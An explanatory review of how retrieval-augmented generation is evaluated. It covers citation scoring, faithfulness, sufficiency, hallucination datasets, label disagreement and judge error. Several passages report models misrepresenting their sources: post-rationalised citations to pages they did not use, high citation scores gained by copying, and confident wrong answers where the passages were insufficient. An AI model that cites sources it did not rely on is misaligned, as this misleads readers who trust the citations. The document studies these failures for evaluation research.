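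People made these judgements by hand. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated them for a benchmark called ALCE, which has 3,000 questions from three datasets. Systems cite passages of 100 words instead of whole web pages. To measure recall, an entailment model reads all the passages cited for a statement together and decides whether they entail it. To measure precision, ALCE marks a citation as irrelevant if two things are true:

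- The passage does not entail the statement by itself.
- The statement's other citations still entail it without that passage.

ALCE also gives the library answer a recall of 2/3 and a precision of 3/4, but the two methods differ when citations overlap. Suppose statement A also cites page 5, which repeats that the library reopened in May. Under the rule from Liu and colleagues, pages 1, 2 and 5 all count, so precision rises to 4/5. ALCE marks pages 1 and 5 as irrelevant because either can be removed while the other still gives the month, so precision falls to 2/5.

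Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ALCE wrongly penalises citations that partially support a statement. They knew of no model that could reliably detect partial support, and ChatGPT did so poorly when they tried it. ALCE agreed with human annotators on 85.1% of recall judgements and 77.6% of precision judgements. About a third of the citations it flagged as irrelevant were acceptable.

Systems can also get high citation scores by copying. When Gao and colleagues used the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and cited that result, citation recall and precision were both 98.7%. But these answers contained only 18.9% of the facts that a good answer needed, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT's own answers. ALCE therefore reports correctness alongside the citation scores.

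Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in four commercial search engines that wrote answers with citations. In early 2023, they put 1,450 queries to each engine. Annotators judged the citations and rated how useful the answers seemed from 1 to 5.

| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
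| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

Perceived usefulness was lowest for the engine with the most precise citations and highest for the one with the least precise. Four products are too few to establish a general rule, but the annotations suggest a cause. Bing Chat, the most precise engine, stayed closest to the wording of its sources, even when they didn't answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution.

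These products are long out of date, but the measures are still in use. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of text generation with evidence, found nine studies that reused ALCE as a benchmark.

Scores become less reliable when developers use them to select answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On one dataset, this raised automatic recall by 8.6 points but human-judged recall by only 4.6.

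### Did the model use the page it cites?

A model can cite a page that supports a statement even if it got the statement from somewhere else. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful only if the page also influenced what the model wrote. "Faithful" here describes the citation, so a text can be entirely faithful to its source and still have unfaithful citations.

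Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the search returns a page that says it is Berlin. The model might read the answer on the page, or it might recall the answer from training and then look for a page that agrees, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The answer and citation look the same in both cases.

They argue that this matters most in fields such as law and medicine, where documents are complex and hard to check. Readers in these fields may trust an answer because it seems to come from the cited document. That trust is misplaced if the model answered from memory and picked a page with matching words.

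Whether the model answered from the page or from memory matters less to readers who open the page, because they can check the statement against it themselves. But a model that habitually answers from memory is likely to fail when its memory and the page differ, and correct citations on easy questions would not reveal this.

Some systems write the answer first and search for supporting pages afterwards, so their citations are unfaithful by design. Gao and colleagues tested ChatGPT this way on one of their datasets. Its answers were almost as complete as when it read the passages first (38.3% of the expected facts compared with 40.4%), but citation recall fell from 73.6% to 26.7%.

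To look for post-rationalisation in a system that reads first, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained for RAG. The experiment had three steps:

1. The model answered questions from Google users, with citations to five retrieved passages.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited a passage for, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document.
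3. They ran the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered document for that phrase.

A few words at the end of a document don't support a factual statement, so the model should not cite them.

| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 55% |

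These figures cover only the cases in which the phrase appeared again in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time.

Wallat and colleagues conclude that post-rationalisation is common and that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The model may have taken the answer from the original passage and then cited the altered document as well because it contained the same words. This would show careless citing, but not that the answer came from memory. They also tested only one model on one dataset, and assumed that the added text did not change how the model found its answer.

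One improvement is to make the model choose between documents. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), a controlled reproduction with smaller models, does this by telling them to give exactly one citation per sentence.

A more direct test, described in *Cited but Unused* (2026), replaces a value throughout the retrieved passages, including their titles, and runs the question again. If the library's rules now give the limit as fifteen, an answer of "fifteen" means the model used the page, while "twelve" means it relied on memory. The test discards cases where the model gives both values or neither, and it excludes questions that contain the value. It could still misclassify a model that uses the page but doesn't give the new value because it is implausible.

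*ProvenAI* (2026) removes one document at a time and checks whether the answer or its citations change. This test can miss a document the model used, because another document may contain the same fact or the model may have learned it in training.

Researchers can also look inside the model. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses activation patching, which swaps internal signals between runs to find the parts of a model that affect its citations. This method requires access to the model's internals, and the parts it finds may not have fixed roles. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work on attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Some heads rely more on the supplied text and others on the model's memory, but they can switch roles when the conflict between text and memory changes slightly.

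### When the passages don't contain the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the retrieved text sufficient if it contains the information needed for a plausible, definite answer. Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in, and the text says only that Ali lives in Paris. The text is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

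Unlike a test of correctness, a test of whether the retrieved text is sufficient to answer the question needs no known answer, so a live system can use it. But sufficient text can still be wrong. For example, last year's library rules may be out of date. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly classified whether the text was sufficient in 93% of 115 human-labelled cases.

Joren and colleagues then used Gemini to sort questions from three datasets by whether their passages were sufficient to answer them. Gemini judged the passages insufficient for 55.4% of the questions from MuSiQue, even though that dataset supplies its own passages.

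Retrieval made the models less willing to decline a question.

| Model | Declined without passages | Declined with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop is desirable, because the passages often contained the answer. But when they didn't, the models still gave many wrong answers instead of declining to answer. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text at all may make a model more confident. These models are from 2024, but Zhang and colleagues later tested 39 models and found a similar pattern.

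The models also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient. They had learned many of the answers in training and could get others right by chance, as on yes-or-no questions. Sometimes they combined a fact from the passages with one from training.

A system that declined every question whose passages were insufficient would lose these correct answers. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency verdict with the model's own estimate of how likely it was to be right, and had the system decline when the combined score was low. Among the questions it did answer, the share it got right rose by 2% to 10%, though the gain was smaller on datasets where the models did poorly overall. For Google's smaller Gemma model on MuSiQue, including the sufficiency verdict brought no improvement.

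### When the passages contradict what the model has learned

*Memory vs. Context?* lists three kinds of conflict: retrieved text can contradict the model's memory, retrieved passages can contradict one another, and the model's memory can be inconsistent, so that the model answers differently when someone rephrases a question.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several studies that reached very different results on how often models rely on memory when a supplied text contradicts it. In a 2021 study that replaced a name in a passage with another, models answered from memory 47% of the time. In a 2024 study that used fluent passages written to support a false answer, they followed the text 96% of the time. In a 2022 study that supplied 50 to 100 passages, they relied on memory less than 3.6% of the time. The quality and amount of evidence seem to explain much of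 the difference.

Newer models can also follow false text. The same paper cites a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was 89.2% accurate on questions that required its own knowledge, but only 33.7% accurate when the supplied text plausibly contradicted that knowledge.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text of a conference keynote, reports that retrieved text was least persuasive to models on facts that change over time or that people dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted a model's resistance to the retrieved text better than how well known the fact was. This is a problem for RAG, because changing facts are one of the main reasons to search.

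When the retrieved page is false, a model that repeats it gets a better faithfulness score than one that gives the right answer from memory. A patient whose search has returned outdated medical advice would want the right answer, even though it scores worse.

Retrieved passages can also contradict each other. If the search results include both last year's rules and the current ones, each version supports a different answer, and a judge that checks only for support will pass either answer.

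### RAGTruth and newer methods

Studying hallucination in RAG requires examples that people have checked. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAGTruth*, a collection of 17,790 responses from six models released in 2023. The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, described restaurants and bars from structured data and customer reviews, and summarised news articles.

Two annotators independently marked the unsupported words in each response, and a third reviewed cases where they differed considerably. The annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole responses and 78.8% of marked spans. They sorted the errors into four types:

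- **Evident conflict:** the response plainly contradicts the source, for example with a wrong number.
- **Subtle conflict:** a change of wording alters the meaning or severity.
- **Evident baseless information:** the response adds details that the source doesn't support.
- **Subtle baseless information:** the response adds an inference, opinion or common assumption.

In one example, the source says that 3D ultrasound scans are best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and that the best pictures are between 24 and 30 weeks. The response gives 20 to 32 weeks for the best pictures. Annotators marked this as an evident conflict, although both numbers are in the source.

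Overall, 43.1% of responses contained a hallucination. The rate was 29.1% for question answering and 68.6% for descriptions of businesses, where models often misread the structured data. Baseless information was more common than conflict with the source. Niu and colleagues counted additions as hallucinations even if they might be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards, but labeled them separately so other researchers could exclude them.

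RAGTruth also tested hallucination detectors on its collection of responses. GPT-4 Turbo, when prompted, flagged 97.9% of the responses that contained hallucinations, but more than half of the responses it flagged contained none. Llama-2-13B, a much smaller model, flagged 80.7% after training on RAGTruth, and 76.9% of the responses it flagged did contain hallucinations. Part of its advantage in precision may come from learning the annotators' conventions, since the training and test responses came from the same collection. Both detectors were much worse at locating the exact hallucinated words, with an F1 of 28.3% for GPT-4 Turbo and 52.7% for the trained model.

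Researchers still test new detectors on RAGTruth. *LUMINA* (2025) uses it with some added responses from a Llama 3 model, and *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also uses it. Good results on RAGTruth mainly show that a detector can find the errors of older models.

A detector trained on these labels learns to find unsupported text, whether or not it is false. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that false claims matter more to users of RAG. Their method, FRANQ, uses faithfulness as one step in estimating whether a claim is true:

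P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true if faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true if unfaithful)

For long answers, FRANQ uses AlignScore, the small checker trained on entailment and similar tasks, to estimate whether the passages support a claim. If they do, FRANQ estimates the chance that the claim is true from the probability the model gave to the claim's words when it had the passages. If they don't, the claim probably came from the model's memory, so FRANQ removes the passages and measures the probability of the same words again. It then adjusts these probabilities using a few hundred labelled examples.

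Suppose a claim has a 0.2 probability of being faithful, and its probability of being true is 0.7 if it is faithful and 0.9 if it is not. Its probability of being true is then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.86, but a faithfulness check alone would probably reject the claim.

To test FRANQ, Fadeeva and colleagues collected long answers to 76 questions and labelled each claim for truth and faithfulness. For the smallest Llama model, 91% of claims were true but only 37% were faithful. Much of this gap arose because the models were prompted to draw equally on the passages and their own knowledge. Even so, scoring the claims by faithfulness would have classed most of the true ones as hallucinations.

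They measured how well each method ranked false claims above true ones, using the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.06, because about 6% of the claims were false. For the same Llama model, AlignScore alone scored 0.075, barely better than chance, and FRANQ scored 0.140. The main version of FRANQ beat all other methods on two of the four models tested. Even so, many of the claims it flags as false would be true.

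FRANQ was more useful when the passages were wrong. In a test with short answers, the researchers used GPT-4o to plant plausible errors in half of the passages. They measured how well each method chose which answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. AlignScore got −0.03, because an answer that repeats a planted error is still faithful to the passage. FRANQ, set up to rely more on the model's memory, got 0.48.

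FRANQ needs the probabilities that a model assigns to its words, which many commercial systems don't provide.

### When the evaluator can't read the source

All of these checks need the text that the system used, which evaluators often can't get when the source is on the open web. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and write long reports with citations. Some links failed because the page was gone, was behind a paywall or blocked automated visitors, or because the connection timed out. For GPT-5.4, 1 of 2,159 links failed, compared with 19.2% for Llama 4 Maverick.

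The evaluator's software can also cause failures. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) describes a tool that mistook a journal reference for a web address and reported that it could not fetch the page. A failed link therefore doesn't prove that a source is missing or show whether the source supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates these two problems for the same reason.

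How evaluators treat unreadable pages can change citation precision considerably. Suppose a report has 100 citations, the evaluator can read 80 of the cited pages, and 72 of those support the statements that cite them. Citation precision is 90% if the evaluator leaves out the unreadable pages, but 72% if they count as failures.

A working link does not guarantee that the linked page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, the factual accuracy of two models' cited claims fell as the models made more searches and other tool calls, while more than 92% of links worked and led to relevant pages throughout.

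Pages also change. If the library updates its rules after a system has answered, a judge that opens the page later may fail a faithful answer or pass an unfaithful one. Developers can avoid this by saving the text the model read, but outsiders who audit a service such as Google's AI Overviews usually see only the answer and its links.

Long pages can exceed a judge's input limit. Joren and colleagues had this problem with one of their judges, so they cut the passages into pieces of 1,600 tokens (words or parts of words) and counted the whole text as sufficient if any one piece was. This method misses evidence that is spread over two pieces. ALCE's 100-word passages fit easily, but they may leave out a condition that appears elsewhere on the page.

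In deep research systems, the model that writes the report may never read the cited pages, working instead from a plan and short notes prepared by other models. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) asks annotators to check each sentence against the plan, the notes and a list of sources the system has verified. If a note misreports a page, a sentence in the report can be faithful to the note but not to the cited page.

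## Why do careful readers disagree about what a source supports?

Researchers test every judge against human labels, so a judge's measured accuracy depends on the quality of those labels. If 10% of the labels in a test are wrong, a judge that makes no mistakes scores 90%, and a judge that shares the annotators' mistakes can beat it. Some wrong labels are slips. In other cases, careful readers disagree and the label records only one side.

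### The "according to" test in practice

Rashkin and colleagues turned their "according to this document" test into a procedure for annotators, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). It has two stages:

1. The annotator reads the generated text without the source and decides whether all of it is understandable. If the text is part of a conversation, the annotator also sees the earlier turns.
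2. If the text is understandable, the annotator sees the source and decides whether it fully supports everything in the text.

The first stage hides the source because annotators who can see it might fill gaps in the text without noticing. For example, one summary mentions a $10 fine in "the bill" without identifying the bill. In the second stage, a single unsupported detail fails the text. The instructions give the example of a response that says the New York subway opened in "late 1904", which fails because the source gives only the year.

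Nine trained, full-time annotators did the work, and five of them judged each text.

| Texts | Understandable: pairs that agree | Understandable: alpha | Supported: pairs that agree | Supported: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 80% | 0.46 | 89% | 0.69 |
| Answers to questions in a conversation | 96% | 0.91 | 89% | 0.76 |
| Chat based on Wikipedia | 93% | 0.60 | 88% | 0.79 |
| Descriptions of tables | 95% | 0.84 | 92% | 0.74 |

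The share of pairs that agree can look high just because one verdict is much more common than the other. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Suppose two annotators each call 90% of texts supported. They would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of texts and disagree on 18%. If they actually disagree on 11%, alpha is 1 − 0.11/0.18 = 0.39. If each called only half of the texts supported, chance disagreement would be 50%, and the same 11% would give an alpha of 0.78.

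Alpha for support was lower for news summaries than for chat, even though raw agreement was almost the same. This is probably because annotators found most of the summaries supported, but slightly under half of the chat responses.

Training had made the annotators fairly consistent with one another, but they agreed less with experts. Two of the researchers agreed on their own judgments of 50 summaries and 50 conversational answers. Measured against these judgments, the annotators' alpha for support was 0.61 for summaries and 0.54 for answers. For whether a summary was understandable, it was −0.04, no better than chance. The annotators were more lenient than the researchers, for example when a response named "John Adams" and the document had only "Adams".

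### Four kinds of disputed case

The formal definition of AIS relies on a "generic hearer", an imagined typical reader. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) object that real annotators differ in culture and expertise, and that guidelines rarely specify how much outside knowledge they may use. The table gives an invented example of four common disputes.

| In dispute | Source | Generated text |
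|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | The library closes on public holidays. | The library closes on Christmas Day. |
| A rounded number | The roof repairs cost £49,600. | The roof repairs cost £50,000. |
| A strengthened hedge | The longer hours may shorten queues. | The longer hours shorten queues. |
| Tone or intent | A member wrote, "I suppose the new hours are fine." | A member was unhappy with the new hours. |

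Most British readers would accept the sentence about Christmas Day, and the usual rule for entailment allows common knowledge. But Christmas Day is not a public holiday everywhere, and the source doesn't give the library's country. The "President Obama" case raises the same question. In a real example from Ding and colleagues, an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. A golf fan knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket, but another annotator may find no support for the claim.

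People often round numbers, and £50,000 gives a fair idea of what the repairs cost. A stricter reader would reply that the sentence doesn't say "about", so the figure is wrong, and that the difference matters if the budget was £49,800. Converting five miles to eight kilometres raises the same problem, since the exact figure is 8.05. Even exact arithmetic can depend on assumptions. Rashkin and colleagues describe a hard case in which a source gives the running times of three films and a text adds them up to give 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all the times are for the cinema versions.

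Changing "may shorten" to "shorten" removes the possibility that the queues stay as they are, so a strict reader would judge the summary unsupported. But writers often hedge out of habit, and if the same source reports a trial in which queues got shorter, the firmer wording may be a fair summary. Ding and colleagues allow a summary to be less certain than its source but count stronger wording as fabricated. They make an exception for quotations whose source is clearly identified, which a summary may state as fact. So "The library will close" could pass when the source contains only the mayor's statement that it will, though many readers would want the summary to mention the mayor.

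The member's "I suppose" suggests reluctance, and a summary that reported only acceptance would miss it. But the words do express acceptance, and the member may write that way about everything. *FECT* (2025), a study of claims about customer service calls, found that annotators could agree on tone when the evidence was plain, as when they all took "That's great news!" as a sign of satisfaction. They disagreed about whether a customer who was "happy with the coverage" of a new plan had chosen it because of the coverage. Much of the disagreement was over claims about sentiment and about how things were related.

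### How many benchmark labels are wrong?

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong and ambiguous labels in 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. Four language models judged each example. Two of the researchers then inspected the 344 examples where a model disagreed with the label and its reasoning passed three automatic checks.

| Result of the inspection | Examples | Share of all 1,749 |
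|---|---|---|
| The label was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The example was ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

The two inspectors initially agreed on only 52.4% of the examples and reviewed many of them again. The most common cause of ambiguity, at 38%, was incomplete or indirect information in the document. Wording with more than one meaning accounted for 30%, outside knowledge for 20% and numerical precision for 10%.

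Seo and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples and re-ranked nine judges by macro-F1. The table shows the top five.

| Judge | Before | Rank | After | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck, 7-billion-parameter version | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| OpenAI o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
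| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

Before the corrections, a developer might have concluded that a small specialised checker was better than o1. The new ranking isn't neutral either, because a label could be corrected only if at least one of the four models disagreed with it, which favours judges that reason like those four. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the ranking, but two of the four come from OpenAI, which also makes o1. The researchers also warn against applying the combined figure of 16% to the original benchmarks, because they had filtered and balanced the examples and did not inspect all of them.

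Most benchmarks give each summary a single label, which should be "unfaithful" if even one sentence is unsupported. *Averaging Bias* presents evidence that people often wrongly pass a summary if most of it is right. Five language models judged every sentence in summaries from four benchmarks. On two benchmarks, the human labels correlated better with the average of a model's sentence verdicts than with its lowest verdict for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five.

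The study then found that all five models had flagged a sentence in 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had passed, depending on the benchmark. An annotator checked 78 of the flagged sentences and found that 61 were unsupported. A judge that applies the rule strictly would be right to flag those 61, but the benchmarks would count its flags as errors.

### Does a model's verdict sway the people who check it?

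In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 235 news summaries from QAGS-C and 1,600 from SummEval, all of which already had human labels. Two of the researchers then adjudicated all 41 QAGS-C cases where the models and the label did not all agree, and the first 100 of 242 such cases in SummEval.

Their published breakdown implies that they changed 22 of the 41 labels and 78 of the 100. That makes 100 changes in total, 72 of them from faithful to hallucinated. On QAGS-C, the new labels raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 86.0% to 90.2% and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%. Gemini stayed ahead on QAGS-C, and GPT-5 Mini stayed narrowly ahead on SummEval.

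The adjudicators may have been biased toward the models, because they could see each model's verdict, its reasons and the words it had flagged. The original label came without reasons, so the models' verdicts were presented more persuasively. When the adjudicators could not agree, the original label, the two adjudicators and the two models each counted as one vote. If the models agreed with each other, their verdict needed only one adjudicator's vote to win. Atasoy and colleagues themselves conclude that seeing a model's reasons can influence adjudicators. The inspectors in the study by Seo and colleagues also worked from a model's reasoning.

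*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem. The researchers used a group of language models to find doubtful labels in 160 examples sampled from each of four datasets. Two of the researchers then labelled the disputed examples in random order, without seeing the original labels or the models' verdicts. The last column of the table is derived from the two before it.

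| Dataset | Labels the models disputed | Labels the experts overturned | Share of disputed labels overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum summaries from the 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

Experts who did not see the models' verdicts overturned between 28% and 62% of disputed labels, so bias towards the models cannot explain all the wrong labels. That bias may still inflate the count. Adjudicators who saw the models' reasons overturned 54% and 78%, but the datasets and models differ, so this comparison does not measure the bias. A direct test would give the same disputed examples to two groups and show the verdicts to only one.

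In *Peerify* (2026), a person settles disagreements between two models whose names are hidden and whose labels appear in random order. This prevents favouritism towards one model, but it doesn't solve the larger problem that the person sees both labels before deciding.

### Where does an error begin and end?

Readers who agree that a sentence contains an error may still mark different words. In "Members can borrow up to ten books", one annotator might mark "ten" and another "up to ten books". If the first annotation is the standard, the second has a recall of 100% but a precision of 25%, which gives an F1 of 40%, even though both annotators found the same error.

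*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six datasets, with 6,461 examples in total, in which people marked hallucinated words. It converts every annotation to a yes or no for each word, with yes for any word that overlaps a marked span. This also reduces graded labels, such as *FaithBench*'s "questionable" and "benign", to yes or no.

The datasets share a format, but their annotations are not consistent. Annotators for some datasets were told to mark as few words as possible, while the instructions for others favoured longer spans. The share of words marked as hallucinated in summaries ranges from 3% in RAGTruth to 47% in a dataset built on the old XSum systems. Much of that gap is due to improvements in the models, but the different instructions probably contribute too.

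Huang and Lane did not measure how well annotators agree on boundaries. The nearest evidence comes from RAGTruth, one of the six datasets, whose annotators agreed less often on spans than on whole responses. *SHAM-Bench* compares human spans with those marked by GPT-5 mini, which overlapped 7,542 of the 10,066 human spans (74.9%). When the model marked too much, its spans averaged 23 words longer than the human ones, and when it marked too little, they averaged 31 words shorter.

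Huang and Lane used GPT-5.4 to identify why GPT-5 mini had completely missed 2,524 of the spans marked by human annotators. GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of these misses to labelling errors, a category that includes acceptable paraphrases and stray fragments. No person checked these judgements, and a model from the same company may overlook the same errors, so the figure only roughly indicates how many labels are wrong.

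### Stricter rules or more labels

Some researchers respond to disagreement by giving annotators stricter instructions. For AIS, Rashkin and colleagues had to decide when a surname is enough to identify a person and when a place name needs a country. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) tells annotators to use only the evidence in front of them, not their own knowledge or a search.

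Strict rules take time to learn and apply. Even after practice, the AIS annotators averaged 264 seconds per summary, so five verdicts took about 22 minutes. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), careful labelling cost about $7.50 per claim. When two more annotators relabelled 50 of the claims, all three sets of labels matched for 94% of them, but the new annotators received the passage behind the original judgement, so they did not have to find the evidence themselves.

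Rules can also lead annotators to agree on verdicts that many readers would reject. If annotators must fail any answer that gives a full name where the source gives only a surname, they will agree more often, but they will fail answers that most users would find clear. Another benchmark with a different but equally strict rule would pass those answers, so the two benchmarks' scores would not be comparable.

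Ding and colleagues instead recorded the disagreement. They labelled 2,044 summary sentences with a scheme that includes two categories for doubtful cases. A sentence is "Out-Dependent" if it follows from the document only with the help of outside knowledge, as with the green jacket, and the annotator has to cite a web page that supplies it. A sentence is "Ambiguous" if different readings would get different labels. One summary says that a factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this if "in 2007" refers to the protests, but not if it refers to the move.

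About 9% of the sentences were Out-Dependent and fewer than 1% were Ambiguous, so most disputes in these summaries were about outside knowledge, which a clear rule could settle. The labelling was demanding. Two graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI did it after training and a quiz. They used web searches, and their labels went through a second review and a check by five language models.

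With extra labels, whoever calculates the score must also decide how to count the doubtful sentences. About 6% of the sentences by GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model in 2025, were unfaithful, and another 16% fell into the two doubtful categories, so its hallucination rate is about 6% or 22%, depending on whether those count as hallucinations. Ding and colleagues left the doubtful sentences out when they measured the accuracy of judges, which gives a cleaner score but excludes the hardest cases.

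A label for doubtful cases can also mix different kinds of cases. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, "Cannot tell from evidence" covers evidence that is off topic, cut off, incomplete or contradictory. In *VISTA* (2025), a study of dialogue, new annotators disagreed with the original labels on 26.4% of turns, mostly because they judged a turn unverifiable. Of the 52 turns they relabeled as unverifiable, 34 contained unsupported or contradicted claims, and the other 18 were mainly opinion or expressions of uncertainty. Anyone counting hallucinations would have to separate the two groups again.

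## How often are automatic judges wrong, and what does that do to the scores?

An automatic judge makes mistakes even if every human label is right, and these mistakes change the scores of the models it evaluates. FACTS Grounding, the Google benchmark that Jacovi and colleagues introduced, is a good example because its developers have published enough about their judges to calculate the effect.

### How FACTS Grounding works

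Google published 860 of the benchmark's 1,719 prompts and keeps the other 859 private, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test. The documents average about 2,500 tokens and run up to 32,000. Judges disqualify responses that don't address the request, and these count as inaccurate. Each judge also passes or fails the response as a whole. One unsupported claim fails it, but greetings and other sentences that need no support are exempt.

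A model's score is the share of its responses that pass, averaged over the judges. In the first version, a response was disqualified only if all three judges agreed, and disqualification lowered scores by 1 to 5 points.

*The FACTS Leaderboard*, from December 2025, replaced the original judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Its developers tested about a dozen combinations of model and prompt against human ratings of 320 responses. The best results were macro-F1 scores of 65.33% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 65.18% for GPT-5, both with the chosen prompt. Because the developers chose the winners on the same 320 responses, these scores may be slightly too high.

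The paper reports precision, recall and accuracy but not the underlying counts. The only split of the 320 responses that fits all the figures is 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded. With a recall of 83.33%, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 210 of the 252 grounded responses. Its precision of 85.71% means it passed 245 responses in total, so it wrongly passed 35 ungrounded ones. The table shows the results of this calculation for both judges.

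| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded responses passed | 210 | 183 |
| Grounded responses failed | 42 | 69 |
| Ungrounded responses passed | 35 | 22 |
| Ungrounded responses failed | 33 | 46 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half of the ungrounded responses, and GPT-5 missed about a third. Most of their failing verdicts were also wrong. GPT-5 failed 115 responses, of which 69 were grounded, and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 75, of which 42 were grounded.

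### How errors compress the scores

The share of responses that a judge passes depends on three quantities:

observed pass rate = s × g + f × (1 − g)

Here g is the true share of responses that are grounded, s is the share of grounded responses that the judge passes, and f is the share of ungrounded responses that it passes. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, s is 210/252, or 83%, and f is 35/68, or 51%. For GPT-5, s is 73% and f is 32%. Averaged over the two judges, s is 78% and f is 42%.

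If 90% of a model's responses are grounded, its expected score is 0.78 × 0.9 + 0.42 × 0.1, or about 74%. The table shows expected scores for other true rates, ignoring disqualification.

| True share grounded | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | 73% | 78% |
| 90% | 80% | 69% | 74% |
| 70% | 74% | 61% | 67% |
| 50% | 67% | 52% | 60% |

A model that never made an unsupported claim would score only 78%. The formula multiplies every true difference by s − f, which is 0.36 here, so the 20-point gap between a model at 90% and one at 70% shrinks to about 7 points. If the error rates are the same for every model, the better model still has the higher expected score, but random variation can more easily hide the smaller gap. Readers who take the scores literally will also think the models are much closer than they are.

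### Correcting a score

Solving the formula for g gives an estimate of the true rate:

g = (observed pass rate − f) / (s − f)

The correction turns an observed score of 72% into (0.72 − 0.42) / 0.36, or about 83%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it for language-model judges and estimating the judge's error rates from responses that people have labelled.

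The correction also magnifies uncertainty. FACTS Grounding reports most scores with a margin of about 2 points either way. Dividing by 0.36 widens that margin to almost 6 points, before allowing for uncertainty about the judges' error rates. The estimate of f for Gemini 2.5 Flash comes from 68 responses, so its 95% interval is about 40% to 63%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s and f are close, as they are for a judge that barely distinguishes good responses from bad ones.

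Correcting scores for a judge's errors works better when the judge is more accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 recognised 87% of the similar ones and wrongly marked 3% of the others as similar. The correction divides by the difference between these two rates, 0.84, which adds little uncertainty.

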